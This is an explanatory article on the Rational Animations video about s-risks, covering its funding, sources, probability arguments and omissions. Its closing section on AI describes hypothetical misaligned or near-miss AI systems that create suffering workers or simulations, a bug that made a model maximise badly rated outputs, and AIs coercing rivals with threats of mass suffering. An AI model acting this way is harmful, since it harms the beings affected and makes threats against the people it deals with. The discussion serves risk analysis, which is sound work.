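# "S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction", the Rational Animations video on risks of astronomical suffering

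## What is the video, and what does "s-risk" mean?

"S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction" is an animated explainer that the YouTube channel Rational Animations released in May 2024. Its script takes about six minutes to read. The video's central claim is that a future in which an astronomical number of beings suffer terribly would be worse than human extinction. The risk of such a future is called an "s-risk", short for "suffering risk". The video also argues that s-risks have a significant chance of coming about and that people alive today can lower that chance.

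### Who made the video

Allen Liu, who posts online as A.G.G. Liu, was the main scriptwriter. The head of the channel, who goes by the pen name Writer, gave substantial feedback along with the rest of his writing team. The text went up on 4 May 2024 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where many readers already knew the subject. *S-Risks* (Liu and Writer, 2024) also credits outside reviewers, including people who wrote several of the works the script cites. Their review is a good safeguard against misreporting those works but a weaker one against a one-sided case, since people who write about s-risks mostly think the subject deserves more attention.

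The script began as a contest entry. In September 2022, *Rational Animations' Script Writing Contest* (Writer, 2022) invited scripts of at most 2,500 words on topics "of longtermist relevance". Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people who do not yet exist, is a moral priority today. Existential risks, the future of humanity, the philosophy behind longtermism and relevant technologies all qualified, and an outstanding script on another topic could also win. Up to four winners, possibly more, would receive $5,000 each. The channel would also animate their scripts and might offer them work as scriptwriters. Liu's script was one of the winners, and the video came out nearly twenty months after the contest was announced.

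Writer also listed the qualities of a good script in order of importance. The first was a source for every claim, so that viewers could see what it rests on. Entrants were also to pick the few points needed for a solid understanding, and to write for a very smart audience that knows nothing about the topic. A gripping opening came only sixth, though Writer warned that a dull one is especially harmful on YouTube. Liu's script mostly follows the first rule. Its seven footnotes cite sources including philosophy papers, American traffic statistics and a novel by H. G. Wells. But some claims have no reference, such as the proposal to reduce the influence of "malevolent" people, which Liu credits to the researcher David Althaus.

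One reader of the announcement, William Kiely, thought the prize was too small. The channel had just hired nine animators, and Kiely argued that the script matters more than the animation. Writer conceded that he was spending far less on scripts than on animation, which is more expensive to produce, and said he hoped to bring in at least one fact-checker later.

Nine animators was a big change for the channel, whose earliest animated videos had a single animator, with Writer as scriptwriter and narrator. Writer and his girlfriend had started the channel in February 2021. In *Introducing Rational Animations*, Writer (2021) said he aimed to bring ideas about rationality and effective altruism to a broader audience and to raise money for charity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good. "Rationality" here means the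 study of how to think and decide better, as the LessWrong community practises it. Writer wanted to spread these ideas without sending large numbers of viewers to the forums they came from, because he feared that too many newcomers would spoil the discussion there.

A grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund covered the first months, paying for equipment and a salary for the animator, and for a new narrator. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation with a programme on global catastrophic risks, then recommended larger sums, with two grants totalling $285,000 in November 2021 and another $1,000,000 in May 2023.

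Sources give two different figures for the next grant, from February 2024. Open Philanthropy originally announced €2,740,000 over two years, about $2.98 million, and still listed that amount in May 2024, the month the video came out. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists €1,370,000, or about $1.5 million, in its record *Rational Animations* (2024), with a note that the amount changed in January 2025. So the grant now stands at about $1.5 million, but the channel could expect $2.98 million when it released the video. The new sum in euros is exactly half the old one, which would fit a funder cancelling the second of two yearly payments, but Good Ventures gives no reason for the change. With the revised figure, Open Philanthropy's recommended support over these years totals roughly $2.8 million. All of it was for the channel's animation costs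 in general, so the total doesn't show what this video cost.

The stated purpose of each of these grants was to fund videos "about AI and AI risk" and other topics in rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology. The s-risk video belongs with the other topics. Liu never mentions artificial intelligence by name, but does include a "sentient computer program" and "artificial or simulated beings" among the possible victims of suffering. The channel addresses AI directly in other videos, such as *RA x ControlAI video what if AI just keeps getting smarter*, which it made with a group that campaigns on the danger of human extinction from AI.

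### Existential risk, scope and severity

Liu explains s-risks by comparing them with existential risks, or x-risks, which are better known. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for good future development. Under the second half of this definition, humanity can survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. A civilisation might collapse and never recover, or stop advancing far below what it could have reached. It might also acquire the most powerful technology possible and use it to build a society that is dismal beyond repair, or start well with that technology and then permanently ruin its prospects. Liu's looser examples are scientific and moral progress that stalls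 for ever or goes backwards, and a squandered resource that could have helped humanity immensely.

Bostrom uses three variables to compare very different kinds of risk. Scope is the size of the population at risk, severity is how badly the event would affect that population, and probability is how likely the event is. Liu first explains scope and severity with two examples. A car crash that kills the driver and devastates family and friends has high severity but small scope, because most of the world never notices. When a famous painting burns, the scope is enormous because millions or even billions of people, now and in the future, lose the chance to see it, but the severity is low because the loss barely changes any of their lives.

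Both examples come from a diagram in which Bostrom plots scope against severity. Scope runs from personal, through local and global, to "pan-generational", which covers all or almost all future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible, through endurable, to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. A fatal crash is crushing in severity but personal in scope. An existential risk is at least crushing and at least pan-generational, which puts it in the far corner of the diagram.

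Bostrom begins with a cautious estimate of how many lives the future could hold. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, that makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of about a century each. His estimates are far larger when he allows for settlement in space or for minds that run on computers. Counted this way, most of what extinction destroys is future lives. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% could rebuild civilisation and carry it on.

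This calculation depends on Bostrom's explicit simplifying assumption that people's lives usually have significant positive value and that the value of separate lives adds up. Losing 10<sup>16</sup> future lives is a catastrophe if those lives are good, but s-risks concern futures in which a great many lives are bad.

### How an s-risk goes further

As Liu and Writer first describe it, an s-risk exceeds an existential risk in both scope and severity. Its scope is wider because extinction can take away only the lives that would otherwise have happened, whereas a terrible future might create additional victims. Liu imagines an industry as cruel as today's worst factory farms, copied across innumerable planets. An s-risk is also more severe because its victims would have lives worse than non-existence.

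Simple arithmetic, in the spirit of Bostrom's additive framework, shows how an s-risk differs from extinction. Suppose the future contains *N* lives with an average value of *v*, for a total value of *N* × *v*, and an empty universe has a value of zero. If the future would have held 100 lives worth +1 each, extinction reduces the total from 100 to 0. If the future instead holds 1,000 lives worth −1 each, the total is −1,000, and every further such life lowers it. Extinction can only reduce the total to zero, while an s-risk can push it below zero without limit. The huge number of possible future lives, which makes extinction such a great loss for Bostrom, also makes a miserable future far worse than an empty one. This calculation assumes that happiness and suffering can be measured on a single scale, which not everyone accepts.

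Bostrom had already left room for this idea, though Liu presents it as a step that s-risk researchers took beyond his categories. Bostrom's diagram has two extra levels in brackets, a "cosmic" scope beyond the pan-generational and a "hellish" severity beyond the crushing. He made little of them in his practical advice. His rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An empty universe and a universe full of torment can both fail that test, and the rule does not rank them, although the difference between them matters most to anyone worried about s-risks.

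Later in the script, Liu gives a more formal definition from a 2016 article by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, which describes s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Significance is relative to how much preventable suffering one expects the future to hold on average. Researchers have since worded the definition in other ways. The 2016 version is broader than the phrase "fates worse than extinction" suggests, because it concerns only the amount of suffering, regardless of how much happiness exists alongside it. Liu gives the example of a universe with many galaxies of happy people and one galaxy of people in extreme suffering. The suffering in that galaxy is cosmic in scale, so it fits the definition, but few people would call the universe as a whole worse than an empty one.

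S-risks and existential risks therefore overlap without being the same. A future in which all of humanity's descendants live in misery would be both an s-risk come true and an existential catastrophe, since humanity's potential would be lost. The single galaxy of suffering might not be an existential catastrophe. Extinction that leaves an empty universe is one, but no suffering follows it. Under the broader definition, viewers can also agree that the suffering galaxy is worth preventing without judging whether a whole future is worse than nothing, a question on which thoughtful people differ greatly.

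Much of this material comes from two research organisations with similar names. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) focuses on s-risks and published the article by Althaus and Gloor. It also hosts a 2017 paper by Kaj Sotala and Gloor from which Liu took the example of the galaxies. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), whose guiding question, according to the podcast Sentientism's interview with Baumann, is how one can best reduce suffering. Liu's most vivid scenarios, including the interplanetary factory farms, draw on Baumann's introduction to s-risks. Liu names only CRS in the script, and CLR appears only in the web addresses of the footnotes.

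S-risks are an obvious priority for people who hold suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that put reducing suffering first. Liu and Writer tell viewers that suffering need not be their only moral concern, and that a person can reasonably worry about s-risks while believing that the best possible futures are "worth fighting for". Liu never uses the term "suffering-focused ethics" or asks viewers to adopt such a view.

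## Why does the video say s-risks are likely enough to act on?

Viewers may agree that a galaxy full of suffering would be dreadful but think it too unlikely to act on, so Liu and Writer spend much of the script on whether s-risks are likely and whether anyone can do something about them. They argue that the future may hold vastly more beings than exist today, that technology keeps increasing the power to make such beings suffer, that suffering on that scale could come about without anyone wanting it, and that people alive now can lower the odds. The script gives no numerical probability for s-risks. The only one it gives is for dying in a car accident.

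### The scenarios and the science-fiction objection

Liu illustrates the danger with three scenarios. In one, tyrants rule whole galaxies and keep them in constant war. In another, interplanetary factory farming spreads through billions of galaxies. In the third, a sentient computer program accidentally ends up suffering terribly, and copies of it run on billions of computers, unable to tell anyone.

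Baumann (2017), the source for all three, is much drier. He gives dictators and advanced warfare a single sentence and spends longer on artificial minds. He argues that people breed farm animals in huge numbers because it is profitable, and may one day create artificial minds in huge numbers for the same reason, without noticing or caring that those minds can suffer. In Liu's version, the program suffers "somehow accidentally". This image is more disturbing, but the argument is weaker because Liu, unlike Baumann, doesn't explain why anyone would make so many copies.

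Liu expects viewers to find s-risks too much like science fiction, and replies that nuclear war began as science fiction too. In *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells imagined bombs made from artificial radioactive elements destroying hundreds of cities. The example shows that people can't safely ignore a danger just because it first appeared in a novel, but it doesn't show how often such predictions come true. Estimating that would require a list of all the catastrophes novelists have imagined, including those that never happened, such as Wells's invasion from Mars. Even if only one in a thousand came true, a scriptwriter could still pick that one afterwards.

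Baumann draws nearly the opposite lesson from the atomic bomb. Medieval knights could not have conceived of it, he writes, so his own examples are "merely informed speculation". He suspects that a significant share of the danger lies in scenarios nobody has thought of yet. That possibility is a good reason not to judge s-risks by the video's three stories, but it is very hard to turn into evidence that the danger is large.

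### From large numbers to large-scale suffering

Liu first argues that there could be "maybe even trillions of times more" beings capable of suffering than today, either because life spreads to more places or because people create artificial or simulated beings. Both are uncertain. Baumann thinks space settlement will probably become feasible unless something destabilises the world first, but adds in a footnote that whether many people will want it is another question. Artificial beings would add to the total only if they can suffer, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes the idea that digital minds could suffer as philosophically controversial.

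If the numbers are right, even a tiny proportion of the future population would be an enormous number of people. A trillion times today's eight billion or so humans is 8 × 10<sup>21</sup>. If one in a million of them lived in agony, there would be 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> victims, a million times the present human population. Brian Tomasik, one of the earliest writers on the subject, explains in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) why he thinks space colonisation is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it. But it could also bring far more happy lives. A larger population makes both good and bad outcomes bigger, so the other steps in the argument have to show that things would go badly.

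The second step is that technology makes people more capable of causing suffering. Liu's examples are weapons of mass destruction and factory farming. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites figures showing that the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970 and was killing about 70 billion a year by 2020. Liu grants that technology has nearly always allowed for both good and ill, and Baumann gives the example of cultured meat, which could make conventional animal farming obsolete. Baumann also admits in a footnote that advanced technology makes everything easier, so this step proves nothing unless somebody has a motive to cause suffering. He cites the "giant cheesecake fallacy", the mistake of thinking that because a powerful technology could make giant cheesecakes, the future will be full of them.

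The third step is meant to fill that gap, and it would be hard to make the case without it.

  

Factory farming is the video's best evidence. Most people who eat meat don't want animals to suffer, but the tasty food they want comes with that suffering. Baumann concludes that technological capacity plus indifference is already enough to cause suffering on a vast scale. Liu adds that people might not realise that some beings can suffer, and that suffering could also come from wars or from attempts to force others to do something.

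It is debatable how much this precedent proves. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the script, *S-risks fates worse than extinction*, one commenter suggested treating factory farming as an s-risk that has already happened, which would answer the "sci-fi" objection. Another replied that a century of factory farming probably doesn't outweigh hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering. Either way, factory farming shows that the mechanism works on one planet. We can only guess whether it would still operate in a civilisation that can settle galaxies and might find it easier to grow meat in vats.

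If indifferent processes can create suffering minds by accident, they can also create happy ones. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor acknowledge this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They reply that anyone who puts even somewhat more weight on preventing suffering than on creating happiness is more likely to see the gamble as a bad one. They also argue that human values are complex and fragile, so fewer arrangements of matter would contain something people prize than something terrible, and accidents should therefore produce terrible things more often. This last argument is hard to check because nobody knows how to count the possibilities.

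### How unlikely scenarios add up

Liu concedes that any specific s-risk story may sound unlikely, but says that together they "can still form a worrying picture". Baumann makes the same point by calling s-risks "disjunctive", meaning that only one of many possible routes has to occur. Althaus and Gloor add that people are bad at judging such combined probabilities. They cite 1993 psychological research on the "disjunction fallacy", in which people rate "A or B" as less likely than A alone. For example, someone might think rain tomorrow is more likely than rain or snow.

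Suppose twenty scenarios each have a 1% chance of happening, and none affects the odds of any other. The chance that none of them happens is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 18%. But if the scenarios can only all happen or all fail to happen, the chance of at least one is still 1%.

The scenarios are probably partly independent. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* claims "many independent pathways" to catastrophic suffering, and points out that a proof that digital minds are impossible would not remove the risk from industrial animal farming. But the scenarios still share some conditions. All three of Liu's require civilisation to survive, and two require it to spread between galaxies. Suppose that all twenty scenarios depend on space settlement, that settlement has a 10% chance, and that each scenario then has an independent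 10% chance. Each is still 1% likely overall, but the chance of at least one is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>), or about 9%, and adding more scenarios can never raise it above 10%.

The probability assigned to each scenario matters even more. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, twenty independent scenarios add up to only about 1 in 50,000. Nobody has a good way of choosing between one in a hundred and one in a million. The Center for Reducing Suffering accepts that the precise probability can't be calculated, and Althaus and Gloor call it "difficult to assess", though they still think it significant. The Center on Long-Term Risk says in its guide that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which the video doesn't mention. Adding up the scenarios is a good reply to someone who dismisses all s-risks because one story sounds silly, but it can't tell us how likely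 s-risks are.

### Baumann's estimate and the seat belt

For viewers who still have doubts, Liu cites Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) for the view that the total odds of an s-risk are "quite significant". In a review of the book, the philosopher Mat Rozas reports that Baumann puts the probability there at no lower than one in a thousand. This lower bound is Baumann's judgement, not a measured frequency. Baumann then weighs s-risks by expected value, multiplying how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. By that reasoning, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an astronomically bad outcome is enough to make preventing it a top priority.

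Rozas objects that this method has no stopping point. If the imagined outcome is bad enough, any probability above zero will put it ahead of everything else. Philosophers call this problem "fanaticism". Baumann told Sentientism that he doesn't see s-risks as a "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for money now and promises in return a fortune that almost certainly doesn't exist. He has a point if the probability is one in a thousand, since people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks, as *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* observes. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price, with the risks of AI in mind, defends a similar rule for safety in general: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can ignore it.

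Liu makes this point with seat belts. The risk of dying in a car accident within the next year is about 1 in 10,000, and people still buckle up because belts are easy to use and they work. That figure is about right, since the US road safety agency NHTSA gives 11.78 road deaths per 100,000 people in 2020, or about 1 in 8,500. This includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a seat belt can't help. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Crashes in 2020* (Stewart, 2022) reports that 23,824 of the 38,824 people killed that year were in cars and light trucks, which works out to a risk of roughly 1 in 14,000.

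The evidence for seat belts is just as concrete. About 90% of adults in front seats wore a belt in 2020, yet Stewart counts more deaths among unbelted occupants (10,893) than among belted ones (10,483). Belts don't explain the whole gap, because more than half of the unbelted drivers in fatal crashes were also speeding or over the alcohol limit. But researchers can use data from tens of thousands of deaths a year to separate these causes.

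S-risks have no such record. Nobody can count past cases or compare worlds that tried a remedy with worlds that didn't. The road figure also covers one year, while Baumann's covers the whole future. Liu rightly adds the condition that small risks deserve attention "if there's something we can do about them". But *Is most expected suffering due to worst case scenarios* (2021) concedes that there may be little or nothing to do about the worst cases, and that some futures may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent there. Baumann sensibly suggests in his introduction that the most effective step might be research into how to reduce s-risks, but that research is not a tested remedy like a seat belt.

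### What people could do now

The fourth step is that action today can lower the odds. One objection, known as cluelessness, is that the effects of present actions on the distant future may be too hard to predict. The Center on Long-Term Risk offers two replies. One is to look for conditions that would last a very long time once in place, and to steer away from the dangerous ones before they set in. This requires predictions only about the near future, although it may still be hard to tell which conditions are dangerous. The other is to help later generations act, since they will know more. Some of Liu's suggestions, such as curing painful diseases and strengthening organisations that promote peace, avoid much of the problem because they are worth doing anyway.

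Liu's first proposal is to widen the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account. The footnote only links to a 2021 paper in the journal *Futures*. The proposal fits the third step well, because if suffering can come from neglect, then fewer neglected beings should mean less suffering. Rozas reports Baumann's worry that moral circle expansion could backfire by encouraging conflict or by leading future people to adopt the wrong values, though Rozas finds such outcomes much less plausible than good ones. The circle can also be too wide, if people extend concern to things that feel nothing. The EA Forum's *S-risk* page lists an October 2025 post titled "The Time of Moral Circle Calibration, Not Expansion", which makes accuracy the goal rather than size.

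A wider circle does little against people who know their victims are suffering and want them to suffer. Liu's second proposal, reducing the influence of "malevolent" people, addresses that danger. It comes from a 2020 article by Althaus and Baumann. Baumann describes the aim as keeping people with psychopathic, narcissistic or sadistic traits out of positions of power. Liu doesn't explain how to do this, and a viewer might reasonably wonder who would decide which people are malevolent.

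Althaus has since come to think that ideologies may be an even bigger worry than individuals. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, he writes that a sadist enjoys hurting people, but fanatics may believe that inflicting extreme suffering on "wrongdoers" is morally good, and they may count most of humanity as wrongdoers. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which he co-wrote and posted in February 2026, develops the idea at length. It defines ideological fanaticism by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. He and his co-authors judge fanaticism a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, all except King Leopold's Congo and the First World War. Those ten account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in the 116 events they studied.

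The authors admit to debatable choices, such as splitting the Second World War into three entries. They count only intentional killing, which leaves out accidental famines and pandemics, and they exclude factory farming for separate methodological and pragmatic reasons. Their table therefore can't show whether malice has done more harm than neglect. They argue that intent will matter more in future because, as technology gives people more control over the world, fewer harms will be accidents and more will reflect what powerful people want. If they are right, factory farming is a less useful guide to the far future than Liu's third step suggests.

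They also surveyed 1,084 people about eternal punishment. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish evil people forever, and gave consistent answers to two related questions. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the share was 19–25%. The sample had at most about 180 people per country on average, so each percentage could easily be off by several points. Agreeing with a survey question is also much easier than creating a hell. Still, the results count against the assumption that almost nobody would want one.

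*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* proposes remedies including protecting liberal democracies, reducing political polarisation and keeping the most powerful AI systems out of fanatics' hands. One commenter thought this focus was too narrow, arguing that confident mainstream ideologies, including liberal ones, can also be dangerous and deserve the same scrutiny. The commenter cited the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia. Between 500,000 and 1 million people died in the killings, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence.

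## What did the script take from suffering-risk researchers, and what did it leave out?

Liu and Writer mostly borrowed accurately. They took their definition of s-risks and their argument about priorities from the article that Althaus and Gloor wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk. But the script leaves out the value judgement that the argument depends on, and almost everything these researchers wrote about AI.

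### How much suffering is enough?

In 2017, Althaus and Gloor's definition still required an astronomical amount of suffering, far more than all the suffering in Earth's history so far. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) used the same threshold. Liu quotes Althaus and Gloor's newer definition, from a version of their article last edited in August 2019, in which they compare the suffering from an event with the "action-relevant" suffering expected in the future.

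Anthony DiGiovanni explains both terms in his 2023 beginner's guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The expected amount is an average over possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. Suffering is action-relevant if intelligent life from Earth may have some control over it. Liu calls such suffering "preventable", which is a good plain translation.

This history helps explain why viewers on the Effective Altruism Forum couldn't agree whether factory farming is already an s-risk. The old wording compares an event's suffering with all the suffering that has ever occurred on Earth, including that of wild animals. One commenter under Liu and Writer's post argued that factory farming was unprecedented when it began, so it could count retroactively. But the commenter who brought up wild animals thought farming might qualify only if it somehow went on for a billion years.

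The new wording excludes past suffering, because nobody can influence it, so whether something counts as an s-risk depends on what one expects to happen next. Suppose farms kill 70 billion land animals a year for another century, 7 trillion in all. Someone who is sure that people will never leave Earth might consider this a large share of all the suffering anyone can still prevent, and call it an s-risk. Someone else might see a 1% chance of a future with 10<sup>20</sup> suffering beings. That person expects 10<sup>18</sup> victims on average, and the farmed animals equal about 1/140,000 of that number. The more suffering people expect, the fewer events they should call s-risks. That would be a strange way to measure how bad something is, but it makes sense for deciding where to put one's effort.

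Liu adds to the confusion by quoting the new definition and then describing s-risks as worse "than anything we've experienced before", which is close to the old test. DiGiovanni handles this better. He says factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history, and uses it as a precedent for s-risks without calling it an s-risk.

### The lottery

Liu credits Althaus and Gloor with the argument that s-risks could matter even more than existential risks. In Liu and Writer's version, possible human futures are like lottery tickets. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets, because it raises the chance that humanity reaches one of those futures. If the bad outweighs the good in the average ticket, buying more isn't worth it. Preventing s-risks improves the average ticket.

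Althaus and Gloor state a condition that Liu leaves out. By a given person's values, preventing extinction is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering exceeds that person's exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. Two people can therefore agree on everything the future will contain and still disagree about whether preventing extinction is worthwhile, which Liu's use of "outweighs" obscures.

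Althaus and Gloor themselves think the ratio is above one, and "plausibly quite a bit larger than that", if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count about equally. By that standard, they think the average ticket is worth buying, though a viewer could easily come away from the video believing the opposite.

Some prominent effective altruists had privately given a much more optimistic ratio of a million to one, which Althaus and Gloor consider far too high given how little anyone knows about the future. They also think the future is less likely to be good than the average suggests, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely but wonderful futures. If one of a hundred equally likely tickets is worth +1,000 and the rest are worth −1 each, the average is about +9, but a single draw has a 99% chance of losing.

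A small example shows how much the exchange rate between suffering and happiness matters. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future would then hold 10 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering. Extinction is worth 0. If one unit of suffering cancels *r* units of happiness, the expected value is 0.8 × (10 − *r*). Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (10 − *r*), and cutting suffering by 10% adds 0.08 × *r*.

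| Exchange rate | One more percentage point of survival | 10% less suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| 5 | +0.05 | +0.40 |
| 10 | 0 | +0.80 |
| 20 | −0.10 | +1.60 |

At a rate of 1, survival and the cut in suffering are almost equally valuable. The cut in suffering becomes more valuable at a rate of about 1.1, but survival is still good until the rate reaches 10, which is also the ratio of happiness to suffering. At 10 survival is worth nothing, and above that it does harm.

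These results assume that raising the chance of survival by one percentage point takes as much effort as cutting suffering by 10%, and nobody knows whether it does. If the same effort could cut suffering by only 1%, preventing extinction would be the better choice up to a rate of about 5.6. Althaus and Gloor give two reasons to think that reducing s-risks takes comparatively little effort. Avoiding the worst futures may require less precision than creating a utopia, which is like hitting a bullseye. And because so few people work on s-risks, the easiest opportunities should still be available. Liu doesn't mention this second reason, although the article's subtitle is "A Neglected Priority".

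Liu's final point about the lottery, that reducing s-risks makes survival more valuable, is correct at any exchange rate. But at a rate of 20, people would have to halve the suffering in the example before survival was worth as much as extinction.

### One galaxy in agony

Some people think that even a life with a great deal of suffering is better than no life at all. For them, a "fate worse than extinction" may be impossible. Liu and Writer call this a reasonable objection and reply that extinction doesn't have to be the alternative. They give the example of a universe with one galaxy of suffering among many happy ones, where freeing the people in agony would be a tremendous good.

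This is the script's cleverest move. The same people exist whether or not anyone frees them, so viewers don't have to decide whether those lives are worse than non-existence, and the argument works for almost any moral view. But it doesn't support the title's claim that such fates are worse than extinction, since a universe like that could be very good overall.

The footnote credits this example to Sotala and Gloor, but it does not appear in their paper. The closest match is in Althaus and Gloor, who imagine an event that creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. They count this event as an s-risk but not an existential risk.

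Sotala and Gloor call this kind of case an "astronomical suffering outcome", in which a fraction of the population suffers more than everything in Earth's history. In a "net suffering outcome", unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. The outcome is "pan-generational" if unhappy lives still outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, would always avoid a pan-generational outcome. But they might accept the suffering galaxy if the happy ones couldn't exist without it. Liu's example avoids this problem with the phrase "all else being equal".

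Preventing suffering might require giving up something else. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI with classical utilitarian goals that is in a hurry to settle space, because by one estimate every second of delay loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. If the quickest robots to build were ones that suffer, it might build them anyway. Liu says that "almost everyone" would agree the galaxy is worth freeing if possible, and that is probably right, but many of them could still refuse to give up much to free it.

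Liu could also have challenged the objection directly. Sotala and Gloor cite a 2016 study of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom judged some conditions, such as relying on a feeding tube, to be worse than death. The patients were partly imagining conditions they had not experienced, and people can be happier in bad circumstances than outsiders expect. Sotala and Gloor themselves cite research in which people in the slums of Calcutta reported more satisfaction with their lives than one might guess. But these doubts apply less to the people who choose voluntary euthanasia where the law allows it.

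### Would extinction be better?

One viewer asked on the forum whether people should want human extinction if it would prevent an s-risk, and mentioned the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which urges people to stop having children. The video's title makes this an obvious question, but Liu never quite answers it.

One commenter under Liu and Writer's post said yes, provided an s-risk was probable enough. Two others gave practical reasons against. Both thought much of what makes extinction more likely also makes s-risks more likely, since a world on the brink of extinction probably has a lot going wrong. They also thought people worried about s-risks should work to prevent them directly.

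The example above supports the second reply. Even at an exchange rate of 20, where survival is bad on average, reducing the chance of survival by one percentage point gains only 0.10, while cutting suffering by 10% gains 1.60. The best outcome is survival without the suffering, which would raise the total from −8 to +8, while certain extinction would raise it only to 0.

The first reply is plausible, but it has exceptions. Althaus and Gloor think greater global stability would probably improve both humanity's chance of surviving and its future if it does. Disaster shelters might improve only the chance of survival, because a rebuilt civilisation might have worse values and fiercer arms races.

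The commenters could have added that human extinction would not end all suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide raises the possibility of suffering animals on other planets, and of alien civilisations that care less about suffering than humans do. If either exists, compassionate human descendants might help, but they might also make things worse, since settling space would give them the power to cause suffering on the same scale.

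None of these replies settles the question in principle. Someone certain that the future would be hellish, and that nothing could improve it, would have good reason to prefer an empty universe, but nobody has grounds for that certainty.

Althaus and Gloor add a reply that the video badly needed. They urge everyone who works on s-risks to compromise with people who want humanity to have a long future in space, since other people's values are often legitimate too and the two groups can achieve more together. Opposing them would also waste effort. In DiGiovanni's example, one group lobbies governments against space exploration while another lobbies for it. If their efforts cancel out, both would have done better to strike a deal. Sotala and Gloor similarly recommend looking for projects that reduce one risk without increasing the other.

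### The missing AI

The narration never mentions superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, although Liu cites a paper by Sotala and Gloor in a footnote whose title begins with the word. Even the argument that many unlikely scenarios add up was about AI when Althaus and Gloor made it. They were answering the objection that it was too speculative to expect powerful agents "with alien values and no compassion" to cause vast suffering.

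DiGiovanni's guide sorts s-risks into three kinds. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing another goal, agential s-risks are ones that somebody causes deliberately, and natural s-risks happen without anyone's intervention. Liu covers the incidental kind with factory farms and the suffering computer program, and the agential kind with tyrants, sadists and war. He does not cover natural s-risks, such as wild animals suffering on planets that nobody has visited.

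AI matters most to the first two. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might cause suffering without any interest in doing so. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that builds worker robots or programs to carry out its plans. Pain may have evolved because it is a simple way to guide behaviour, and an indifferent AI might give its workers something like pain for the same reason. It might also run detailed simulations of people to study psychology, then delete them. Both cases depend on whether programs can suffer, but they include a reason for mass copying, which Liu's story of the suffering program lacks.

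An AI with almost the right goals could cause more suffering than one with completely wrong goals. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, but an AI trained to reduce suffering has to represent it, and a small error could make the AI increase it instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide calls this a "near miss" and gives a mild real example. In 2019, OpenAI researchers tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as many of them as possible.

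This possibility means that widening the moral circle, one of the video's main proposals, might backfire. An AI that has learned to care about more kinds of beings could harm more of them if it goes wrong in this way. The possibility also complicates work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Sotala and Gloor expected in 2017 that such work would probably reduce s-risks as well. By 2023 DiGiovanni thought it unlikely to reduce them reliably, because it could make near misses more common and give malevolent people control of a powerful tool.

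Liu also says little about the danger of threats. He mentions beings "trying to force others to do something against their will", but doesn't explain why compassion could make this worse. Suppose one powerful AI cares about suffering and its rival does not. The rival can threaten to create huge numbers of suffering minds unless it gets its way, and the threat works only because the first AI cares. If they fail to reach a deal, the rival may carry out the threat, even though both would have preferred an agreement.

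Researchers in cooperative AI try to prevent such failures by designing AI systems that can reach agreements with each other and with people. A commenter under Liu and Writer's post was surprised that the video didn't mention the field, since avoiding conflict between AI systems seemed to be a priority for CLR. The commenter was right about CLR, which had published a research agenda on the subject in 2020, four years before the video.

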